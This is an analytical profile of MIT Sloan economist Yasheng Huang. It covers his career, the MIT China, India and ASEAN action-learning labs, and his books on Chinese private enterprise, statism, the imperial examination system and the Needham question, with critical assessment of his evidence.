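# Yasheng Huang: the career and ideas of an MIT scholar of China's economy and technology

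## Education, academic posts and the MIT China and India Labs

Yasheng Huang (黄亚生) is a professor of global economics and management at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He comes from Beijing and has made his academic career in the United States. His field is political economy, the study of how political institutions and interests shape economic outcomes, and vice versa. He writes about how politics has shaped China's economy, mostly in the reform era, the period since 1978 in which China moved from central planning towards markets.

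Journalists and editors now also ask him about artificial intelligence. Although he is not a computer scientist, he can explain the institutions behind Chinese technology. In one press piece listed on his MIT Sloan faculty page, he argued that China competes with the United States in AI, electric vehicles and electronics while also competing with much poorer countries in textiles, and that keeping wages low has been fundamental to its manufacturing success. In another, he traced Chinese AI capabilities to the keju, the imperial civil service examination, which he dates from 587, and to the 1,300 years of "doing problem sets again and again" that followed. Both arguments depend on claims about the Chinese state that he has been developing since graduate school.

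### Degrees and posts

According to the CV on his website, Huang earned a BA in government, magna cum laude, from Harvard College in 1985. He worked as a junior consultant at the World Bank in Washington in 1987–88 and as a consultant at the bank's resident mission in Beijing in 1988–89. He finished his PhD, also in Harvard's Department of Government, in 1991. His dissertation was on how China's provinces responded to the central government's investment policies between 1977 and 1989. In 1996 he published a book on a related subject, *Inflation and Investment Controls in China*.

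Huang was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan from 1991 to 1997, when he moved to Harvard Business School as an associate professor. Some online biographies list him as an associate professor at Michigan in 1987–89, but his CV places him at the World Bank in those years. He joined MIT Sloan in 2003 as a tenured associate professor and became a full professor in 2008. From 2013 to 2017 he was also an associate dean, in charge of action learning and international programmes. He has held the school's Epoch Foundation chair since 2018.

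Both of Huang's degrees are in government, Harvard's name for political science. People often call him an economist because he teaches in a business school, holds a chair in economics and management, and has published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. But his early papers, in journals such as *World Politics* and *The China Quarterly*, dealt with bureaucracies, local officials and what the central government can learn about them. In keeping with his training in political science, he tends to explain an economic result by looking first at who held power and what they wanted.

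He has also held posts in China. He was a special-term professor at Fudan University in Shanghai from 2006 to 2011, and Hunan University made him an honorary professor in 2009. Fudan also became a partner in the teaching programme for which many business students know him.

### The labs: origins and method

In action learning, students work on a real organisation's problem for course credit. The British researcher Reginald Revans coined the term in 1972, according to MIT Sloan's history of the subject. The school opened its first modern action learning course, Entrepreneurship Lab, in 1992. In 1999 Simon Johnson and Rick Locke followed it with Global Entrepreneurship Lab, or G-Lab, which sent students to start-ups abroad. China Lab and India Lab split off from G-Lab in 2008, and Huang taught both.

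China Lab was a joint venture from the start. Tsinghua SEM, the economics and management school of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes it as an initiative of MIT Sloan, Tsinghua, Fudan and Lingnan College at Sun Yat-sen University. MIT Sloan's history dates both China Lab and India Lab to 2008, but the school's podcast summary, *India Lab '09*, calls the 2009 round of India Lab the inaugural one. Most likely, the course split off in 2008 and the first teams went out the following year. A third course, ASEAN Lab, covers the countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and first ran in spring 2023.

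In the early years, half the students on each team came from an American school and half from a Chinese one. Each Beijing team in 2009 had two students from MIT and two from Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua SEM's *Business School led to the China-Lab* (2009). The four client companies included CreditEase, a lender, and Tarena, a training firm. A few years later, in the lab's seventh spring, small and medium-sized enterprises made up three quarters of the mainland firms. The Chinese business schools chose most of them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Entrepreneurial spirit across borders*.

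The procedure is closer to a consulting engagement than to a class assignment. MIT Sloan's *Economy and Business in Southeast Asia* (2023), the syllabus for the first ASEAN Lab, sets it out week by week. Firms apply for a place. Students bid for projects in early February and form teams of four, each with a faculty mentor who advises and grades but does not manage the client. Each team first agrees with the firm on the problem to be solved. It then writes a work plan of seven to ten pages covering scope, method and timetable, which a representative of the firm signs at the start of March. The team next writes an interim report of 20 to 30 slides, or the equivalent in prose, based on research done from campus. The students spend ten working days at the company in the second half of March and deliver a final report in mid-May. The mentor's assessment counts for 65% of the grade, class participation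 for 25% and the client's feedback for 10%.

Alongside the project there are lectures and case discussions, which reflect Huang's own interests. In 2020–21 the China course was called "China at a Crossroads" and covered China's political economy (MIT Sloan, 2020). By spring 2023 the teaching had shifted heavily towards relations with the United States. MIT Sloan's *Economy and Business in China* (2023) includes three consecutive sessions titled "Technology Wars", on the chipmaker TSMC, the telecoms company Huawei and the video app TikTok.

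MIT Sloan charges the client firms no fee, but they bear some costs, and the terms seem to have become stricter. In the China Lab of the 2010s, some firms covered flights and basic expenses and others apparently did not. Under the terms in MIT Sloan's *Asia Lab*, hosts of the current course must pay for the team's economy airfare and lodging, and recent hosts have budgeted about $12,500 to $15,000. That is still cheap for three months of work by four MBA students, who average 29 years of age and five years of work experience, though it is not a trivial expense for a very small firm.

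Huang writes in *Teachings* that the labs have served more than 300 companies in China and India since 2008. All of MIT Sloan's labs together worked with more than 1,000 host organisations between 1999 and 2019.

### What the projects produced

A China Lab project with Fudan is a fair example of the usual work. The client, Changeway, sold preparation courses in China for a professional qualification in project management and wanted to enter the American market. According to Fudan School of Management's *Fudan-MIT China Lab*, the students researched what competitors offered and charged, where to rent a venue and what it would cost, and how American students felt about classroom teaching. This is standard market research, which a large company would buy from an outside firm but a small one might well skip.

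Other assignments were less like the usual business-school case. One team reviewed the products, services and markets of Malong Hongshi, a company in a rural county of Yunnan province. A team member with a background in medicine and venture capital told the South China Morning Post, in *Entrepreneurial spirit across borders part 2*, that the company's practices were surprisingly close to those of Western firms. In 2013 students prepared an investor presentation to help Grameen China raise operating capital, and met Muhammad Yunus, the founder of the microlender Grameen Bank. In 2009 an India Lab team drew up educational and business models for a chain of rural business schools that the industrialist Vinay Rai hoped to open. Later India Lab teams did nine projects with the payments company Paytm, beginning when it was a start-up.

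The best-documented recent projects come from Southeast Asia. In *New Action Learning Labs*, Igoe describes two teams that worked in spring 2024 for the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur, which MIT Sloan helped found. One team compared the school's executive courses with 35 rival programmes and proposed splitting the school's courses into short modules, each leading to a certificate. The other studied the new one-year MBA. It interviewed staff and found four offices working in parallel on parts of the student experience, so it recommended consolidating this work. It also recommended targeting recruitment better.

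Some ASEAN Lab teams include students from the Sasin School of Management in Bangkok. Natasha Sumetpong, a Sasin student, was on a team that advised a Thai manufacturer on how people and machines should work together. She recalled in Poets&Quants' *MIT Meets Bangkok* (2026) that her MIT teammates had split the problem into workstreams and set deadlines within a week, before the group had fully defined the scope. She found this jarring at first but later thought it had kept the team moving.

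There is some evidence that the courses benefited students. MIT Sloan studied the effects of action learning in 2017–18, under Huang's supervision, and reported short-term and long-term benefits for careers and personal growth. Huang says the effect on students grew over time. However, the school was assessing its own teaching, and much of its evidence came from surveys of students and alumni. The study also covered action learning across the school, so its results don't show the effect of the China or India courses separately. Huang drew on the study for a keynote speech in Bangkok about management education, according to Sasin's *Action Learning in the Age of AI* (2026).

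The evidence that the client firms benefited is thinner and consists mostly of testimony. CreditEase, one of the 2009 clients, returned repeatedly. Its representative, Dawei Liu, told the course's managers that the chance for his own managers to work with the students made it worthwhile every year, according to Tsinghua SEM. The firm's return is stronger evidence than praise alone, but CreditEase paid little or nothing for the service, and it could have valued working with bright students without earning more as a result. It is still unclear whether the recommendations raised sales or helped companies survive.

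### Which labs still run

MIT Sloan's biography of Huang states that he runs the China, ASEAN and India Labs, but this looks out of date for the China and India Labs. India Lab was already missing from the list of courses in MIT Sloan's *Action Learning in a changing world* (2022). China Lab ran in spring 2023 under a rule against travel to mainland China, after two years of fully remote projects, and the school announced in that term's syllabus that it would not offer the course in 2023–24. The travel rule may be the reason, since the course was built around visiting companies, but this is an inference. MIT Sloan (2026) lists neither lab in its catalogue for 2026–27.

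ASEAN Lab is listed there, taught by Huang, John Grant and Rachel Card. The school is renaming it Asia Lab, under the same course number, and has widened it to include Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong. MIT Sloan's *Asia Lab* includes no other part of China in the course's scope. The programme, which began by sending students to small firms in Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan, therefore continues without mainland China.

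Alongside China Lab, Huang directed a training programme for women entrepreneurs in Yunnan from 2015 to 2018, with funding from the Goldman Sachs Foundation. During the 2010s, China Lab teams also worked for companies whose heads had taken part in 10,000 Women, Goldman Sachs's programme of business education and mentoring for women in emerging economies.

### Food safety and policy work

Huang's largest research grants have been for work on food. The Walmart Foundation gave $7.5 million over five years, from 2016, for a study of systemic risk in China's food supply chains. His CV calls him principal investigator of this project in one place and co-principal investigator in another; MIT Sloan uses the second title, which is more likely to be correct. The study was still under way when ChinaFile (2022) published its biography of him, but MIT Sloan now refers to it in the past tense. His CV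 lists a second five-year project on the same supply chains, with $10 million from the West Hope Group, for which he was both principal investigator and fundraiser. Earlier, in 2013, he was an investigator on a US Food and Drug Administration grant to study adulteration in China's pharmaceutical supply chain.

Huang's research on food regulation fits his study of Chinese institutions, because states differ in how well and how openly they inspect food. One result was a 2023 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, which he wrote with Qihua Gao, Yuze Sui and Karen Zheng, on the Chinese Communist Party and regulatory transparency in the food industry.

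His policy work has grown as relations between Washington and Beijing have worsened. He briefed President Barack Obama on the Chinese economy at the White House in May 2013, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, in 2022. Since 2020 he has sat on a task force on US–China policy at the Asia Society, a New York organisation that promotes ties between the United States and Asia. His CV also lists a Hoover Institution task force on semiconductors from 2021. He spent 2023–24 as a visiting fellow at the Kissinger Institute, part of the Wilson Center in Washington. The Wilson Center's *Yasheng Huang* lists his project there as "Conceptualizing the Chinese State". It was partly about the right ways to engage with China.

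Huang is faculty director of the MIT-China Program, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Yasheng Huang*, and co-chairs the committee implementing a university report on engagement with China that he helped write. Outside MIT, he is president of the Asian American Scholar Forum and belongs to an advisory council on US–China collaboration run jointly by two Washington think tanks, Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In March 2025 he became a non-resident honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, where he focuses on the Chinese economy and technology.

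## Why China grew: private firms, foreign capital and the state

Huang has written four main books on the modern Chinese economy in thirty years, though the fourth is a revised edition of the third. In all of them he asks who gets to invest. He first explained how the Communist Party restrained investment, and now argues that its control of capital has left ordinary Chinese people poorer than they needed to be.

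### How Beijing restrained the provinces

*Inflation and Investment Controls in China* (1996), which grew out of Huang's dissertation, examines how the early reforms gave provincial leaders reason to overinvest. Beijing let the provinces keep more of their revenue and approve more of their own projects. A leader who built a steel mill gained jobs, tax income and a reputation for getting things done, while the resulting excess credit and rising prices hurt the whole country. A leader who held back alone would lose the mill and barely reduce inflation.

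Huang credited the Party's personnel system with keeping this from getting completely out of hand. Beijing gave up much of its economic control but kept the power to appoint, promote, transfer and dismiss provincial party secretaries and governors. An official who hoped for a post in the capital had to weigh a project's local benefits against the displeasure of the people who would decide on that post. This only works if the centre knows what the provinces are doing, and in the same years Huang published papers on administrative monitoring and on China's statistical agency. He also reported that leaders with close career ties to the centre, such as members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held investment down more than leaders who rose within their province, as this explanation implies they should.

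Other scholars, including the economist Yingyi Qian, at the time credited China's growth to competition between provinces with real economic autonomy. Huang agreed that the provinces had this autonomy but thought it worked only because politics had stayed centralised. One weakness in his account is that Beijing was slow to use its power. Consumer prices rose by about 19% in 1988 and 24% in 1994, although each time Beijing brought inflation down to around 3% within three years. Another weakness is that Beijing doesn't assign officials at random. If it sends trusted people to provinces where it has already decided to cut spending, their career ties may explain less of the cuts than they seem to.

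### Foreign investment as a symptom

*Selling China* (2003) is about how the power to restrain investment is also a power to choose who invests. Foreign direct investment (FDI) is investment from abroad that gives the investor ownership and a say in running a business. China attracted a great deal of it in the 1990s. Huang found this odd, although most commentators took it as a sign of strength. Chinese households and firms saved an unusually large share of their income, so the country was not short of capital. Much of the foreign money also went into simple, labour-intensive manufacturing, where foreign owners had no special technology to offer.

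Huang's explanation starts with the state-owned banks, which lent according to a political ranking of firms, with state enterprises at the top and domestic private firms at the bottom. The law was also biased against domestic private firms. A 1979 law on joint ventures committed China to protecting foreign owners, but Chinese entrepreneurs in the 1980s had no proper legal framework for registering a company as private. A private garment maker with export orders but no bank loan could either stay small or bring in a Hong Kong partner who had cash and the legal standing of a foreign investor. State firms had loans but often used them badly, which made them poor competitors. Foreign investors took up the opportunities that were left open, so FDI grew partly because Chinese private firms were held back.

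The inflow also has more ordinary explanations. China had cheap labour and a huge potential market, and Hong Kong and Taiwanese manufacturers already knew the Western buyers. Some of the "foreign" money was Chinese money that its owners had sent out through Hong Kong and brought back to claim tax breaks. That practice inflates the figures, but it rather supports Huang, since nobody would bother with it if domestic owners were treated equally. FDI fell from about 6% of GDP in 1993 to under 2% by the late 2010s, while Chinese private firms grew much larger. Huang's theory would predict this, but so would several others, because any economy that grows this fast will depend less on foreign capital.

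### The bet on India

In the same year, Huang and Tarun Khanna, a Harvard Business School professor, applied the argument to India in a *Foreign Policy* article, "Can India Overtake China?" India received far less FDI than China, but it had better capital markets and courts and had produced competitive private companies such as Infosys and Wipro. Huang and Khanna suggested that home-grown entrepreneurs might give India the advantage in the long run.

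India has fallen much further behind China in income per person since 2003. According to the World Bank, GDP per person that year was roughly $1,300 in China and $550 in India, a ratio of a little over two to one. By 2024 the figures were about $13,300 and $2,700, or about five to one. India's economy now grows faster than China's, but even if its GDP per person grew two percentage points a year faster than China's, India would need about eighty years to catch up.

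The article also underrated what Chinese private firms could do under the existing system. Alibaba and Tencent became two of the world's largest internet companies. Still, both raised early money from foreign investors, Alibaba from SoftBank of Japan and Tencent from Naspers of South Africa, which fits the argument of *Selling China*.

Huang thinks countries should be judged by how well they have done relative to their own economic potential, not simply by their growth rates. He was already asking in 2006, in the title of a chapter for a competitiveness report, whether China and India were performing well by that measure. The approach is reasonable because the two countries started with different levels of schooling and health, but the claim is very hard to test without an estimate of potential that doesn't depend on how they actually performed. In his latest book, Huang compares China only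 with its own past.

### Who owned the rural firms

Huang prefers the 1980s. In *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008) he argued that private business in the countryside started China's growth and that policy turned against it in the 1990s. His argument depends heavily on who owned the township and village enterprises. Officially, the term covered all businesses located in rural townships and villages, whoever owned them. Western economists mostly took it to mean businesses owned by township and village governments, and they built theories to explain why public firms had done so well. One theory was that, where the law did not protect private property, local government ownership protected a firm from the rest of the state.

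Huang checked the official definition and figures. The State Council, China's cabinet, introduced the term "township and village enterprise" in March 1984 and defined it to include individual businesses and partnerships among peasants, as well as firms that townships and villages sponsored. The Ministry of Agriculture counted just over 12 million of these enterprises in 1985, of which 10.5 million were private and 1.57 million were collective, meaning that a local government owned them. A World Bank study with Chinese academics had described the mixed ownership correctly in 1990, but it had little effect on the theorists.

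On the definition he is clearly right. How much follows from it depends on what one counts. These are the private shares of the sector that he gives in his 2012 article, or that follow from its figures:

| Measure | Year | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1985 | 87% |
| Employment | 1985 | 41% |
| Gross output | 1987 | 32% |
| Employment | 1989 | about 50% |
| Wage bill | 1989 | 45% |
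| After-tax profit | 1989 | 58% |

The sector employed 69.8 million people in 1985, an average of about 26 in each collective firm and fewer than three in each private one. Most of the 10.5 million private firms were families with a workshop, a stall or a truck.

Huang has two answers to this. First, some collective firms were in fact private. Their owners often registered them as collectives with the local government for protection, and dropped this "red hat" when the law allowed. The car-parts maker Wanxiang is a well-known case. Second, private firms mattered most where people were poorest. In 1987 they produced 70% of the sector's output in Hebei, a mainly rural province, and 6% in Shanghai. The second answer is stronger as an explanation of how China reduced poverty, because nobody knows how many collective firms were private.

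Those who credit local government have good evidence too. Firms that official statistics classed as township- and village-owned raised their share of China's industrial output from 14.6% in 1985 to 27.8% in 1996. Xu and Zhang (2009) take a middle position in *The Evolution of Chinese Entrepreneurial Firms* that seems to me hard to improve on. They argue that these enterprises trained entrepreneurs and served as a stepping stone while private property lacked legal protection.

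### The turn of the 1990s

Huang's most original research concerns how private firms got credit. *How Did China Take Off?* (2012) argues that China freed much of its rural finance at the start of the reforms, then reversed almost all of this in the early to mid 1990s. His main source was a 22-volume collection of bank documents that researchers had not used before. In 1984 the Agricultural Bank of China let interest rates float and waived collateral for household businesses. By 1990, rural cooperative foundations, local savings and loan bodies controlled by their shareholders, operated in 38% of rural townships. The government took away their deposit business in 1993 and outlawed them, along with all other informal finance, in 1998.

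An influential 2005 paper by Franklin Allen, Jun Qian and Meijun Qian treated informal lending as the way China grew without liberalising its banks. Huang replied that the state could execute people for unlicensed lending, so allowing it at all was a considerable liberalisation. Meijun Qian later worked with him on a large survey of rural households. Close to 30% of the households reported receiving credit in 1986–91, against 10% in 1995–2002. Having a Party member in the family made no difference to a household's chances of getting credit in the first period but improved them in the second.

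Huang blames a change of leaders. Zhao Ziyang, who had pioneered rural reform in Sichuan, fell from power during the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Jiang Zemin and Zhu Rongji, who had both run Shanghai, took over economic policy and moved money towards cities, infrastructure and state firms.

The most detailed challenge came from the left, in the sociologist Joel Andreas's *A Shanghai Model* (2010). Andreas praised Huang's use of neglected documents and surveys but objected to his free-market reading of them. Huang replied in the same issue of *New Left Review* with *The Politics of China's Path*. Both thought the 1980s had been the better decade, but they disagreed about why that period ended.

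Andreas dated the rural decline to the mid-1990s and linked it to a fall in grain prices in 1996 and the privatisation of township and village enterprises soon after. Huang replied that most of these firms had been private all along, and that the public ones were already losing heavily when local governments sold them. This is a good answer on privatisation, but Andreas has the better case on timing. Rural enterprises' share of GDP rose from 6% in 1978 to 26% in 1996, so they kept growing for years after the leadership changed. Tighter credit may have taken time to hurt them, but if so, 1989 was less of a break than Huang suggests.

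They also disagreed about welfare. Andreas argued that rural schools and health care suffered the worst damage in the early 1980s. Huang replied that parents took children out of school then because farm and business incomes had risen, and that enrolment had largely recovered by the mid-1980s, whereas in the 1990s higher fees kept children away. His reply answers the point about schools but not the one about health care, because most rural medical schemes collapsed when the communes that paid for them broke up.

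### Growth after the turn

The economy went on growing at about 10% a year for two decades despite the 1990s policies that Huang considers harmful. He argues that they changed who benefited from growth. Real rural income per head grew by more than 10% a year between 1978 and 1988 but by only 4% between 1989 and 2002, less than half the rate of GDP. Household consumption fell from about 50% of GDP in the 1980s to around 35% by the time of the 2012 article. Huang admits that the income data handle migrants' wages poorly.

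Huang's case is strong on the distribution of growth but weaker on poverty. By China's very low official poverty line, the number of rural poor fell by 154 million between 1978 and 1988, which Huang calls the best record of the reform period. But by the World Bank's higher line, about 750 million Chinese were still poor in 1990, and nearly all of them had escaped poverty by the late 2010s, mostly under the policies he criticises.

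In *The Theoretical and Practical Implications of China's Development Experience* (2011), the historian Philip C. C. Huang thinks that neither private firms nor the older township enterprises can explain growth after the mid-1990s. In later work he gives much of the credit to the party-state, whose local officials raised money from land and competed to attract investors. Yasheng Huang doesn't deny that they did this, but he objects that infrastructure and state finance on this scale came after the takeoff and so cannot have caused it. In the 1980s China had no such building programme, and it ran trade deficits in most years. This is a good argument against tracing the whole boom to the state, but it doesn't show how much roads, ports and power stations added later.

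Eric X. Li, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, made the political version of the case in a 2013 TED talk, crediting China's success to one-party rule. He said that the Party adapts, promotes officials on merit and has the public's support. He and Huang had already debated this in *Foreign Affairs* that year, where Huang warned that the leadership had avoided political reform since 1989 and relied on fast growth for its legitimacy, which would hurt it once growth slowed. Huang then answered the talk in a critique for TED, "Why Democracy Still Wins".

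One-party rule cannot be the whole explanation, because China also had it during the famine of 1959–61 and the Cultural Revolution. But Li can fairly ask why twenty years of very fast growth followed the end of political liberalisation. Growth has since slowed to around 5%, as Huang expected, though economies usually slow as they get richer, whatever their political system.

### From capitalism to statism

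The second edition came out in January 2026. Huang had listed it under the working title *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics Revisited*, but it appeared as *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*. Statism is his word for an economic policy that favours state ownership, state finance and state-led investment over private firms. He thinks China moved from socialism to state capitalism and then, under Xi Jinping, to statism. He dates the end of the reform era to 2018, when China removed the term limit on the presidency.

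Huang's account of the 1980s is largely the same, but he now puts much more weight on politics. In 2008 he argued against gradualism, the view that each reform leads naturally to the next. He now concedes that his evidence on the countryside may not rule out a weaker version of that view, since China was still privatising state firms and opening to trade in the 1990s. But he thinks what has happened under Xi disproves even the weaker version. In his view, political change drives economic change, and the reforms went backwards when politics did.

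Huang then has to explain why millions of people started businesses in a dictatorship with no secure property rights. His answer, which he calls directional liberalism, is that they compared the China of 1978 with the China of 1976, not with a Western democracy. Under Mao, a trader could expect to be arrested. Deng Xiaoping was credible because everybody knew Mao had purged him twice. People felt personally safe before their property was secure, and that was enough for them to start businesses. By the same reasoning, entrepreneurs are holding back today because Xi is moving in the opposite direction.

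The idea is persuasive for 1978 but difficult to test. China's score in the Polity IV database, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy, rose only from −8 in 1976 to −7 in 1980 and has stayed there through most of what Huang describes as liberalisation and reversal. He therefore relies largely on his own judgement of which direction politics was moving, and he risks inferring it from how entrepreneurs behaved. To show how low China's starting point was, Huang also cites an estimate by the economist Martin Ravallion that about two thirds of the poverty reduction of the 1980s came from undoing Mao's mistakes. The estimate also means that no later government, however liberal, could have repeated the gains of that decade.

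The edition also addresses infrastructure more directly and extends Huang's criticism of Shanghai. The chapter called *What Is Wrong with Shanghai?* in 2008 is now *What Is Wrong with Shanghai and with Its Model?* Huang's example is Pudong, the business district across the river from the old city. The authorities evicted rural residents there for little or no compensation, auctioned the land, and used the difference in price to pay for the city's development. He reports that the poorest Shanghainese became worse off in absolute terms, and that the city produced fewer patents than the neighbouring provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangsu. He argues that Shanghai's former leaders applied the same model to the whole country after 1989.

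His description of the present is less controversial than his history. In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) also find a bolder state, which acts as owner and regulator and expects markets to serve the Party's ends. Huang also claims that this has caused household income to lag behind GDP, and his 2026 writing on wages starts from that claim.

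## Examinations, autocracy and invention in Chinese history

Huang's books on the reform era describe what a powerful state did to private business. *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, which Yale University Press published in August 2023, is about how the Chinese state became so powerful. EAST stands for examination, autocracy, stability and technology. Huang traces China's autocracy, its stability and the course of its technology to one institution, the keju, or imperial civil service examination. *Foreign Affairs* named it one of the best books of 2023, according to MIT Sloan, which dates the paperback to 2025.

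### How the examination worked

Chinese rulers examined candidates for office long before the keju, but mostly through irregular oral interviews of recommended candidates. Huang credits Yang Jian, the founder of the Sui dynasty, with turning this into a regular system in 587 and opening it to many more men, although women could never take part.

Later rulers opened the examinations to more people. Wu Zetian, China's only female emperor, brought in more men from outside the nobility and made the palace examination, which the ruler conducted, a regular event. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, paid for about 2,300 preparatory schools in a country of some 2,400 administrative units, as Huang told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). The examination system lasted until 1905.

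A Ming candidate had to get through provincial, metropolitan and palace examinations. According to Huang's essay *The exam that broke society*, adapted from the book, about a million men regularly took the qualifying tests, about 4% of candidates passed the provincial examination, and about 400 men reached the final round. Candidates had to memorise close to 400,000 characters of Confucian text, starting between the ages of three and five. The average age at passing the final stage was 32. Gui Youguang failed the provincial examination six times, passed it at 34, won his final degree at 59 and died at 65.

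### From examination to autocracy

Huang first argues that the keju examination gave commoners a real way to rise, but only within the state. Commerce, religion and independent scholarship therefore lost talented people who might have organised them. Even candidates who failed had often spent their best years preparing for it.

The syllabus then shaped how these men thought. It was fairly broad at first but narrowed after the Song dynasty (960–1279). The Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty restricted it to Neo-Confucianism, a pared-down version of Confucian teaching that gave the ruler more authority. The Ming added the "eight-legged essay", which had eight prescribed sections and between six and twelve paired sentences. Huang conjectures that emperors chose Confucianism partly because there was so much of it to memorise, since a long text with approved answers makes a good standardised test.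 He counted 11,184 paragraphs in the early Confucian classics, against 1,783 for Legalism and 1,161 for Daoism.

In Huang's account, the result was a state without an organised society. China had merchants, monks and intellectuals, but no church with its own finances and no lasting learned societies. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* he compares Henry VIII, who had to fight the Pope to end his marriage, with the Wanli emperor, who met resistance only from his own officials and only over which son should succeed him. Huang argues that autocracy became stable because the people best able to oppose it had accepted its terms. Before the keju, emperors often executed ministers who disagreed with them. Afterwards such ministers usually resigned, which he takes as a sign that their disagreements no longer threatened the throne.

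In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States also introduced civil service examinations without becoming autocracies. Huang argues that this was because parliaments, parties, churches and companies were already competing for able people by then, so the bureaucracy was one career among several.

Huang understates how much organised society China had. He told Kuo that it had no guilds, but in a 1984 book on Hankou, the historian William Rowe described merchant guilds that ran much of the city's public business in the nineteenth century. A safer, narrower claim is that no guild or temple could defy an emperor as the Pope defied Henry.

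### A test on Ming candidates

Huang and Clair Yang of the University of Washington tested part of this chain in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* (2022), published in *The Journal of Politics*. They used records of 12,752 Ming dynasty examination candidates to estimate how family background affected each man's results. They used the number of his wives as a proxy for family wealth and his father's official position as a proxy for political connections.

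At the provincial and metropolitan levels, where the examiners did not know whose paper they were marking, neither measure had a statistically significant effect. At the palace examination, where the emperor presided and the candidates' backgrounds were known, men from wealthier families did worse. Huang and Yang conclude that the system let commoners in at the bottom but kept independently wealthy men away from the top. They connect this with a wider change between the seventh and tenth centuries, when Chinese rulers began to stay in power longer and were deposed less often, mainly because conflict within the elite declined.

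The number of wives a candidate had is a crude measure of his wealth. Kuo joked that a man with several wives had other things to do than study. A man might also have remarried because his first wife had died, which is more likely for older candidates. Huang answers that historians have no data on these candidates' landholdings and must use the records that survive.

A more serious problem is that the 12,752 may have been mostly men who succeeded. The palace examination produced 100 to 300 graduates every three years, or roughly 9,000 to 28,000 over the whole dynasty, so the sample is about the size of that group and tiny compared with the million who regularly sat the qualifying tests. A sample of mostly successful men can't show whether money helped a boy become one of them. It could also produce the palace result even if the emperor was unbiased. If rich families could buy better tutoring,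 a poor man who reached the palace would on average be more able than a rich one, and would tend to beat him there.

The state may have kept rich men from the highest posts, but it also sold them many others. According to figures Huang and Yang cite, the examination supplied 50% to 70% of officials at its peak in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and the purchase of office supplied another 20% to 40%.

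### Scale and scope

Huang fits this into a more general framework of scale and scope. According to Santikarn, who summarised a talk Huang gave at Cambridge, the framework draws on *The Size of Nations* (2003) by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore. Scale means uniformity and reach, such as one ruler, one doctrine and one test for everybody, or a government that can spend heavily on a single programme. Scope means diversity and autonomy, whether of ideas, religions, firms or centres of power. Huang thinks a country needs both. In his view, India has too much scope, today's China has too much scale, and the United States has plenty of scope but too little scale to agree on basic public health.

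Huang argues that in the reform era China kept its political scale and found scope elsewhere. Provinces ran nearly identical economies that competed with one another, and Beijing judged their leaders largely on GDP growth. Huang sees GDP as a modern counterpart to the examination score. It was a flawed measure, but officials could understand it, and judging them by it was better for ordinary people than promoting them for loyalty.

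The rest of the scope came from abroad. China sent students to the United States before the two countries had diplomatic relations, and a Chinese scientist who moved from Tsinghua to MIT gained both training and academic freedom there. Technology start-ups used Hong Kong's legal and financial system and took foreign venture capital. This usefully corrects the view that Chinese technology is due to state support alone.

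Huang told China Leadership Monitor in 2023 that only the scale remains under Xi Jinping, and that it may shrink too if slower growth leaves the state with less to invest. He also worries about succession. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that an autocrat creates a rival by naming an heir early but risks a struggle by waiting. Term limits had eased this problem in China until their removal in 2018. Huang says Xi's anti-corruption campaign has purged some four million officials, and he thinks the campaign has made it dangerous for Xi to step down.

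Huang's framework is easier to apply to the past than to the future. He concedes that the right balance is "a bit of a guesswork". Unless scope is measured independently of results, one can always say that a successful country had enough of it.

### Counting inventions

Huang did, however, try to measure the results for technology. Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became the leading Western historian of Chinese science, asked why China, long ahead in technology, did not produce modern science and the Industrial Revolution. This is known as the Needham question. Huang thought the existing answers were speculative and that nobody had established when China's technological decline began.

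Huang and a group of Chinese academics spent six years, with about 40 research assistants, digitising the inventions recorded in Needham's 27 volumes and by Chinese historians of science. The American and Chinese national science foundations turned down his applications, so he raised the money privately. The database has more than 10,000 entries, from about the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century. It follows the historians' judgment of what counts as an invention, and Huang says he has no independent ability to second-guess Needham.

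His measure of inventiveness is the number of inventions in a period divided by China's population at the time. In a 2023 lecture that Stanford's China centre summarised in SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, he divided the results into three eras:

| Era | Inventiveness |
|---|---|
| 4th century BCE to 6th century CE | Peak |
| 6th to 13th century | First decline |
| 13th to 20th century | Second decline |

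Chinese invention peaked between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the Sui reunification in the 580s, when rival kingdoms fought each other and Buddhism and Daoism competed with Confucianism. Huang calls this China's European moment. He says the peak falls in the same period under a newer version of the measure, which gives more weight to important inventions. On this evidence he dates the decline about a thousand years earlier than most historians do.

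Because Huang divides inventions by population, a constant flow of inventions would appear as a fall of about 85% between the height of the Han, when China had roughly 60 million people, and the mid-nineteenth century, when it had around 400 million. Yet an invention doesn't become less useful because more people share it. The early population figures are also poor. Officials counted about 56 million people in 157 and only 16 million in 280, partly because the state had lost track of many households. If Huang's population estimates for those centuries are too low, they exaggerate inventiveness in the period where he finds its peak.

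Technology can also keep improving while the rate of invention falls. Needham was asking when Europe overtook China, which depends on how advanced each was relative to the other. Huang and Needham could both be right, because China may have begun to invent more slowly after the sixth century and still have been ahead in the thirteenth.

The full analysis is to appear in *Reframing the Needham Question*, which is under contract at Princeton University Press. Huang and his co-authors had finished about two of its six chapters by August 2023. He presented the project at Harvard in April 2024. Harvard University's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024) puts the number of co-authors at four. MIT Sloan still listed the book as under contract in late 2026, but the listing may be out of date, since the same page also described *Statism with Chinese Characteristics* as under contract months after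 it was published.

### Does the timing fit?

Huang admits that the Song dynasty is a challenge to his thesis. The dynasty expanded the examination, yet it also produced or developed gunpowder weapons, movable type and the magnetic compass for navigation. He replies that even the weighted count favours the earlier period, and that the Song was already moving towards a single ideology.

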